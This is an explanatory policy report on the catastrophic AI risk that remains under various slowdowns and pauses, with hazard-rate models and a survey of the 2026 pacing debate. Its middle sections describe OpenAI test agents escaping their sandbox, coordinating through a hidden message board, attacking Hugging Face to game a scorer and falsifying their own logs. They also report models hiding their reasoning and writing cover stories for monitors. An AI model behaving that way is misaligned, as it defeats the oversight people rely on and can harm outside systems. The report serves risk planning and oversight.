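# Planning for the catastrophic risk that remains when frontier AI is slowed or paused

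## What residual risk is and what slowing AI would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. In 2026 many of the people who build these models began to call for ways to slow their development. Their main worry is that AI now does a growing share of the work of designing its successors, so capabilities could advance faster than anyone can understand or control them. A slowdown is any policy that makes more capable models arrive later than they otherwise would. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a government or company has taken its chosen measures, such as a slowdown.

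Suppose a government secures a one-year slowdown in AI development. Its emergency planners keep a list of disasters for which they hold stockpiles, rehearse responses and reserve money: pandemics, floods, long power grid failures and, recently, a catastrophe caused by AI. They might take AI off the list if the slowdown removed the danger. If it only reduced or postponed the danger, AI would have to stay on the list, and somebody would have to work out how large the remaining danger was.

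### Residual risk, mitigation and preparedness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines residual risk as the risk remaining after "risk treatment", in a vocabulary that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints. Treatment is any process that modifies a risk. ISO's examples include removing the source of the risk, changing its likelihood or consequences, and deciding not to start or continue the risky activity. So even a permanent halt to frontier AI would count as a treatment, and a planner could still ask what risk remained after it.

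According to ISO's notes on these terms, residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, treatment can create new risks, and controls do not always have the effect their designers assumed. A planner therefore cannot find the residual risk by crossing off a list of known AI dangers the ones that a slowdown addresses. ISO also treats accepting a risk as an informed decision and makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review. Planners who judged the remaining AI risk small enough to accept would still need to monitor and review it.

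*Residual risk* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines the term as the disaster risk that remains even when effective reduction measures are in place, and for which "emergency response and recovery capacities must be ..." The definition therefore includes a duty to prepare even when those measures work, which implies that a government should keep its capacity to respond after a successful AI slowdown. It does not specify how much capacity is needed, or what kind. UNDRR wrote it for disasters such as earthquakes and epidemics, where past events give some guide to the answer.

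A United Nations expert report, from which UNDRR took its terms, divides disaster risk management into three kinds. Prospective management tries to keep new or greater risks from developing, for instance through better land-use planning. Corrective management removes or reduces existing risks, for instance by strengthening old buildings. Compensatory management strengthens people's ability to withstand risk that nobody can effectively reduce, through preparedness, recovery plans, insurance and contingency funds. Slowing frontier AI is mostly prospective, since it acts on models that do not exist yet. Securing models already in use would be corrective, and a government could complete a slowdown without doing any corrective or compensatory work.

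Mitigation is action taken before a catastrophe to make it less likely or less severe. Preparedness means arranging in advance to detect, contain, survive and recover from a catastrophe that happens anyway. UNDRR's *Mitigation* (2017) limits the word to lessening the impacts of a hazardous event, but notes that climate policy uses it for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is closer to the meaning AI policy needs. Slowing AI is mitigation, and so is a safeguard that keeps a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. Stockpiling protective equipment for hospitals treating the victims is preparedness, and UNDRR's *Preparedness* lists stockpiling and contingency planning among its typical activities. Slowing AI does not itself create such a stockpile, but it gives governments more time to build one.

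Planners also need to distinguish existential catastrophes from those that societies can recover from. A catastrophe is harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties upward. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The United Nations experts describe a large-scale disaster as one that requires national or international assistance. After an existential catastrophe, nobody could provide that assistance, and there would be no survivors in control to lead a recovery.

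Preparedness against an existential catastrophe therefore has to work while the event is still growing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described what an early stage might look like in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would keep rising as models became more powerful. Useful preparedness would include detecting and breaking up such a network in its first days.

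Much of the writing on slowdowns concerns only existential risk. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say explicitly in *How to pace the US frontier* that this is their focus. It is worth checking which risks are included in any estimate of remaining risk from this literature, because a policy that leaves little existential risk could still leave a good deal of risk of catastrophes that humanity could recover from.

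### From a hazard rate to a probability

United Nations experts define disaster risk as potential loss "in a specific period of time". The period matters for AI because a slowdown changes how long the world spends at each level of danger. A claim that a policy leaves a 5 percent risk means little unless it is clear whether the risk is 5 percent a year or 5 percent in total before some date.

Analysts handle this with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Write h for the hazard rate and S for the chance that the world has so far escaped. Over a very short time dt, S falls by h × S × dt, since only a world that has escaped so far can suffer its first catastrophe now. Starting from S = 1, this gives S = e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. When the rate is constant, H is just the rate multiplied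 by the time. The probability of catastrophe within the period is whatever is left:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, then H = 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, and P = 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3 percent. Adding the monthly rates gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a first catastrophe can't happen in June if one has already happened in March. The difference hardly matters over short periods at low rates. Over ten years at the same rate, however, H is 1.2, which can't be a probability, while the formula gives about 70 percent.

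The conversion makes monthly and per-decade risk estimates comparable, and it shows that a low monthly rate can accumulate into a large total. It does not help estimate h itself. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so every hazard rate for frontier AI is largely a matter of judgment.

### Kinds of slowdown

The term "slowdown" covers policies that have little in common except their effect on timing. The fullest list comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios and policy plans for advanced AI. They define pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability.

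The simplest option is a pause for a fixed time. A pause stops the development of more capable models, either for a set period or until a condition is met. In Lifland and colleagues' version, the government orders companies to stop improving their frontier models, including internal ones. It could enforce the order by making companies use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models for outside customers. Existing models would therefore stay in use, perhaps more heavily than before. Lifland and colleagues see this pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

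Companies have also paused on their own. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government sites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

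A halt until proven safe has no set end date, and development stays stopped until someone shows that it can continue safely. Calls for a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are an example. The AI Safety Newsletter described an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, that called for such a moratorium and had more than 50,000 signatories. A halt of this kind could last a few months or for ever, depending on who judges the proof and how strict they are.

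Limits on research computing power slow AI development without stopping it. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to serving outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so the proposal would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be giving the improvements to its competitors. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust the percentages.

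Waiting periods aim more narrowly at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. A company may train a new model but must wait before using it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues propose a wait of perhaps nine months. They argue that this would slow progress and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends.

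Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Safety and security work is exempt, according to a summary by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026).

The total delay from such waits depends on how many generations of models they apply to. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate the start of full self-improvement from the dangerous level (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Six waits would add up to 84 days at 14 days each, about a year and a half at 90 days each, and four and a half years at nine months each. These are upper limits, because researchers and older models keep working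 during each wait.

The last option is a cap on assessed risk. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company's work creates, and the government would forbid anything above a set level. Lifland and colleagues give 1 percent existential risk a month as an example. They consider this the ideal form of regulation because the other rules restrict computing power or dates, which affects risk only indirectly. Under a cap, a company could move ahead where it had a strong case for safety, and it would have a reason to choose a safer method even if that method needed ten times as much computing power. But the assessments are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with this rule than with a cruder one. A cap also makes the residual risk explicit, since the law would set a permitted level above zero.

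Amodei prefers something between a halt and a cap. He had earlier suggested limits on research computing power. According to the second part of Parekh's summary, *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026), he now favours capability thresholds, under which a public agency could block a model that reached a given level of ability without safety and security measures to match.

### The 2026 debate over pacing

In early June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI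 in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Lifland and colleagues published their menu eight days after the letter. Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, set out a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. His second essay, on 30 November, proposed principles for legislation and announced the 14-day wait, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. The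 same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Amodei's September essay argues that an extra year or two from pacing, if well used, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that risks never fall to zero but that the right choices can make them very small. He rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

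Critics find this far too little. Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who has to stop rather than brake from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, had made a related complaint that the July letter underplays the danger and treats security measures and oversight as though they could restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted both the letter and the complaint in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). He thought Soares was right in direction but too harsh, since vaguer wording let people sign who disagree about how bad things are.

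By December the argument had reached Congress. Of three bills on frontier AI, the draft SAFE AI Act is the first to deal with pacing directly, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capability or how many resources go into them. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt work, but most of the other provisions would take effect only after 18 months, six months longer than the slowdown the planners were counting on.

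## List the dangers that a slowdown leaves in place

All these proposals change when companies build more capable models. None removes existing models, and most would bind only some of the world's developers. Harm could therefore still come from models already on sale, copies anyone can download, stronger models that companies keep for themselves, new ways of using old models, developers outside the rules, and whatever companies build after the slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved several of these at once.

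### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July OpenAI began a round of cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software from inside a sandbox meant to block internet access and contact with other agents. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and they reached the internet through the same service.

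METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated the others, sending out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the rest could use the results. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

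The agents did all this to pass a test. They had found a way to cheat, but expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. METR's figures are approximate, because it had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

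OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand the board's significance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

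The July agents hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei thinks a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater capability could have done catastrophic damage. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The July agents cooperated, persisted for days, made sacrifices for the group and tried to tamper with the evidence. Their limited skill and narrow aim limited the damage. A more capable generation would have more skill whether or not anyone had corrected the misalignment, and Amodei's botnet warning is based on this reasoning.

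OpenAI has some evidence that the misalignment is easier to suppress than this suggests. It ran the tests without many of the safeguards used on the models it sells. Adding the usual ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent set up the message board that 1,200 eventually used. The attack also went ahead even though some agents refused to take part.

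A ban on training ordered on 7 July would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI had already built the model mainly responsible and was only testing it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence) and says it might be the last.

### Models already in use

Companies would keep selling their existing models during most kinds of slowdown. These models pose a state hazard, a danger that accumulates for as long as they are in use. The danger could even grow if a pause shifted computing power from research to customers.

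There is already some evidence that such models misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tests show what the models will sometimes try, but provide little evidence of how often customers encounter such behaviour.

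Companies also release models that they consider dangerous in some respect. In September OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly, even though Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. If a pause began after such a release, only those access limits and other safeguards would protect people from the model's dangers.

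A company that runs a released model on its own computers can still watch for misuse, ban customers, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Governments could require all of this without slowing AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) point out that if a halt came after somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run, governments would have to control everyday use as well as training, which is much more invasive. Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to come before anyone trains such a model.

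### Open-weight models

A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and a slowdown cannot recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities.

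How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed frontier. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on short tasks that test particular skills, but only a seven-month-old one in long simulated attacks on a corporate network. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

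Later figures are similar. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap on its page *Open-weight models*, which put the successor model GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity in October 2026. Across all abilities, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months between January and May. *How far behind are open models?* gives a range of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private tests. The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions may have been in a model's training data.

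AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A pause by American companies would not lengthen that time for abilities their models already have, because Z.ai and its Chinese competitor DeepSeek could keep developing their own models. OpenAI expects that open models will soon be comparable to those involved in the July attack. If the lag stays at 6 to 7 months, that would happen in early 2027, whether or not American companies pause.

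### Stronger models inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Mills (2026) reported their views for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

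Mills's sources are anonymous, and some may want to influence the debate they describe, but public evidence supports part of what they say. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an internal research model drove the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has also described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff use heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and that it has no plans to sell (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

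One proposal under discussion, keeping future frontier models for internal use only, would make it harder for outsiders to misuse them but would do much less about loss of control. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In July, OpenAI's internal tests were less protected than its customers' use of its models, because the company had not extended all of its customer-facing safeguards to those tests. Internal models may also help build their successors, so a company could slow its releases and still develop new models quickly.

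A slowdown therefore has to cover internal training and use, and someone has to be able to check compliance. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company might automate its AI research in secret, and gives several reasons the secret might not last: employees could leak it, foreign intelligence agencies could find out, and the company might need customers to train its best models. Each of these would reveal the work only after it had begun.

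### Wider use and better tools

Even if nobody trained another model, the harm from existing ones could grow. The July agents, for example, gained abilities by sharing discoveries and dividing up work, without any change to the underlying models. New software that helped agents cooperate could have the same effect, and a rule about training would not cover it.

Attackers can also get more out of a fixed model by spending more on it. In AISI's simulated network attacks, models generally got further as they processed more text, up to a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. On shorter tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost 28 cents. At those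 prices, the same budget would buy an attacker roughly 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so it is hard to know how many of those attempts would succeed against a well-guarded company.

Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Software companies have long relied on attackers needing time to study a fix. That protection weakens as more people learn to use models like this one, even if the models don't improve.

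Better tools can make a model safer too, as OpenAI's hundredfold reduction shows. But a company has to choose to use them, and someone running a downloaded model can leave them out.

### Rivals and covert projects

A slowdown by one company leaves its competitors free to continue. In August OpenAI paused some of its work on new models, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The same problem arises between countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after about six months of an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

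Once both countries have joined an agreement, the worry is that one of them will cheat. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed attempt to estimate how much cheating could happen. It describes a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments would police each other. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so inspectors could control new supply. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators could trace others through sales records. The chips would then go to data centres that the other side could audit.

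The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes the worst about the rest, that China has hidden them and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Computing power is a main driver of progress, and the group calculates that a project with so little of it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a burst of AI self-improvement that could give China a decisive advantage. The agreement should therefore achieve its purpose within about that time. Astral Codex Ten adds that arms control treaties often collapse anyway. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

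There are reasons to doubt both numbers. Sales records may not lead to smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), a US security think tank, collected reports of smuggling that included a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, and arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million. Smugglers had labelled some shipments as tea or toys. A joint search with China would find more smuggled chips than American export controls do now, but no two governments have ever tried one.

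The decade also depends on how quickly training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and about 15 after eight. Their draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. This is why MIRI's proposal bans some AI research as well as large training runs. The AI Futures Project's estimate likewise depends on keeping new methods away from the hidden project.

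Supporters of a halt have answers to the objection that AI development would continue elsewhere or in secret. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the campaign group PauseAI argues for a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. Governments would track chip sales, and the energy and buildings needed for large-scale training would be hard to hide. The group thinks non-state developers probably couldn't build human-level AI in secret until at least a decade after the large companies could. A ban would also remove the commercial motive. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI.

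AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that verification could start now, with human inspectors from the US and China inside the frontier companies. They would have access to the buildings and could read internal messages, code and records of computer use. This looks like a strong way to monitor companies whose locations are known, but it wouldn't find an undeclared laboratory.

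Neither campaign claims its measures would stop every leak. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well theirs would work, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement. PauseAI concedes that a national pause, or an international one without proper enforcement, could be worse than no pause, because less careful developers might reach advanced AI first.

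### Models built after the slowdown

Most slowdowns end with companies building the models they had put off. Each advance to a more capable model carries its own danger, called a step hazard, and waiting does not remove it. The danger might even increase if computing power that builds up during a pause (a compute overhang) lets companies advance faster afterwards.

Research in the meantime could make those models safer. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. They would lift their restrictions only after certain conditions were met, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. PauseAI would wait for proof that developers can build AI safely, so it expects no wave of unsafe models when the pause ends. That expectation is reasonable if the proof is sound and governments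 keep the pause in place until they have it.

The AI Futures Project's scenario also ends in superintelligence. Before that, developers pause for several years once their models are about as capable as the best human experts. They confine these models to guarded data centres and use them for safety research, although they cannot yet be sure the models are aligned. The plan depends on the confinement working throughout the pause, and Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the confinement would not hold a true superintelligence.

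### Effects by type of slowdown

Different kinds of slowdown affect these dangers quite differently. The likely effects below assume that each rule binds every frontier company in the countries that adopt it, including work on internal models, and that governments add no other safeguards. A harm that is only delayed also shrinks if researchers use the time well.

| Source of harm | Fixed-term pause | Halt until proven safe | Limits on research computing | Waiting periods | Cap on assessed risk |
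|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models in use | Untouched; possibly worsened if use grows | Untouched; possibly worsened if use grows | Possibly worsened, as more computing goes to customers | Untouched | Reduced if the cap covers models on sale |
| Open-weight models already released | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Stronger models inside companies | Reduced if all computing must go to customers; otherwise untouched | Reduced if the halt covers internal use; otherwise untouched | Reduced | Delayed | Reduced |
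| Wider use and better tools | Possibly worsened | Possibly worsened | Possibly worsened | Untouched | Reduced only if assessors count it |
| Outside developers and covert projects | Possibly worsened, as rivals catch up | Possibly worsened if national; reduced if global and enforced | Possibly worsened | Possibly worsened | Possibly worsened |
| Models built later | Delayed | Removed while the halt holds; reduced afterwards if the proof is sound | Delayed | Delayed | Reduced to the permitted level |

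## Calculate how delay changes the chance of catastrophe

Most of these policies delay stronger models without removing the danger those models pose. The delay can lower the total chance of catastrophe, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending mainly on what people learn in the meantime. The economist Li Gan (2026) models this effect in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* for the takeoff period, when AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost all mental work. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

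### State hazard and step hazard

State hazard grows each month a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard arises because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Let F stand for the capability of the best model, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. A model of capability F has a state hazard of h(F) a month, and each unit of capability gained adds a step hazard of k(F). If capability rises at a pace of v a month, the hazard rate is

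h(F) + k(F) × v

Cumulative hazard, H, is this rate added up over time. In a short time dt, capability rises by dF = v × dt. The step part contributes k(F) × v × dt, which is just k(F) × dF, so the pace drops out. The state part contributes h(F) × dt, which equals h(F) × dF / v. Adding up over all levels of capability gives

H = ∫ h(F)/v dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first term grows with the time spent at each level of capability, so halving the pace of progress at every level doubles it. The second term does not change, because it depends only on how far capability rises.

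Suppose the current model has a state hazard of 1 percent a month and the next advance has a step hazard of 0.05. If the advance takes six months, H = 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, and the chance of catastrophe is 10.4 percent. If a slowdown means it takes twelve months, H = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, and the chance is 15.6 percent. A full pause postpones the step hazard but does not reduce it.

Slowing AI therefore lowers the risk only if something else improves. In Gan's model, that is mainly safety knowledge, meaning methods for aligning, interpreting and testing models. A stock of safety knowledge S multiplies every later hazard, both state and step, by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves each hazard.

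Waiting another month adds w, the state hazard of the model already in use, and removes m × A, where m is the knowledge gained that month and A is all the hazard still ahead. Waiting therefore lowers the risk if m × A is greater than w. This condition is easy to meet early in the takeoff period, because the models in use are fairly weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead. It becomes hard to meet near the end, when the current model is dangerous and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

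### A 12-month pause worked through

Gan's main example starts from two judgments by the AI Futures Project. A full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while a cap on assessed risk would lower that chance to about 40 percent. Other forecasters put the full-speed risk much lower.

The formula P = 1 − e^(−H) converts both judgments into cumulative hazards. A 75 percent risk is H = −ln(0.25) = 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is H = −ln(0.60) = 0.511. The regulation would have to reduce H by the difference, 0.875.

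Gan models the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Safety research continues at its usual 5 percent of computing power. Computing power does not grow during the pause, so development then follows the full-speed path a year late. The only unknown is how quickly safety research reduces hazard. Gan solved for the rate that would bring the risk to 40 percent and got 0.0861 a month, which means each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

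At that rate, twelve months of research add 12 × 0.0861 = 1.033 to S. This multiplies all hazard after the pause by e^(−1.033) = 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds some hazard because the first model stays in use. Its state hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge builds up, adding 0.018 over the year. The total hazard is 0.493 + 0.018 = 0.511, which corresponds to the 40 percent risk.

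The 40 percent is an input to the calculation, so the result can't confirm it. Gan also assumes that the AI Futures Project's regulation would act as a pause, which is debatable. In Gan's simulations, a cap close to the group's example would not slow anyone until about month 13, when the models are already much more dangerous.

The example is more useful for showing how little hazard early waiting adds. The year of waiting adds 0.018 of hazard and removes 0.893. To offset the hazard added by such a pause, safety research would have to remove only about 0.17 percent of later hazard a month, a fiftieth of the fitted rate. But three quarters of the hazard in Gan's scenario falls in the last three months of the full-speed path, and from month 15.9 onwards, another month of waiting raises the risk even if research reduces hazard at the fitted rate.

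The risk also depends on how companies use their computing power during the pause. If they move all the computing power they use for capability research to safety, they learn 2.16 times as fast, and a pause at the start leaves a risk of about 15 percent instead of 40 percent. If they devote everything to serving customers, as in Lifland and colleagues' version of a fixed-term pause, they learn half as fast as usual.

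Safety research can also reduce risk without delaying any models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a rule that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged. Every model arrives on its original date, and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. A slowdown reduces the risk further by giving the research more time before the dangerous models arrive.

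### If safety research achieves nothing

To isolate the effect of slowing, Gan set the learning rate to zero. The table compares that case with the fitted rate and a quarter of that rate. Each policy delays some level of capability by up to about a year, and the full-speed risk is 75 percent in every column. The figures are changes in percentage points.

| Policy | Fitted learning rate | A quarter of that rate | No learning |
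|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on research computing | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| 12-month pause, research computing moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| 12-month pause, all computing moved to customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
| Capability research only with older models | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

The limits on research computing cut capability research's share of computing power from 50 to 7.7 percent and raise safety research's share from 5 to 25 percent. They also lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 30 months. If companies learn nothing from the extra safety research, the limits only add time at each level of capability, and the risk rises to about 80 percent.

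The rule on older models is a severe version of the waiting periods that Lifland and colleagues proposed. Gan uses a lag of 21 months, compared with their nine, because a year's delay requires a lag that long. A lag slows research most late in the takeoff period, when models have recently been improving fastest. Companies therefore spend the extra months using their most dangerous models. With no learning, the risk rises to about 92 percent.

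Both pauses still lower the risk a little, although by the earlier formula a pause in which nobody learns anything should only add exposure. The formula assumes that development resumes at its old pace, but in these simulations it resumes faster. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a company has four times as much after a year. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so research then resumes at twice the speed it would otherwise have had at the same capability. A 12-month pause at the start therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months.

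Moving through the later levels faster reduces the time spent with dangerous models. For a pause at month 0, waiting adds 12 × 0.00235 = 0.028 of hazard, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. Total hazard, H, falls from 1.386 to 1.213, which lowers the risk by 4.7 points to about 70 percent. All the benefit comes from the growth in computing power.

A later pause holds a more dangerous model in place. By month 12.8, the state hazard is about 0.022 a month, more than nine times its starting level. Waiting twelve months then adds about 0.27 to the cumulative hazard, the same amount that the faster progress saves. Month 12.8 is therefore the break-even point, after which a pause without learning raises the risk. A pause that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the break-even point is month 30.

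### Compute overhang

This build-up of computing power, the compute overhang, lowers the risk in Gan's calculation, although people usually cite it as a reason not to pause. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists it among the factors that could raise AI risk. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended.

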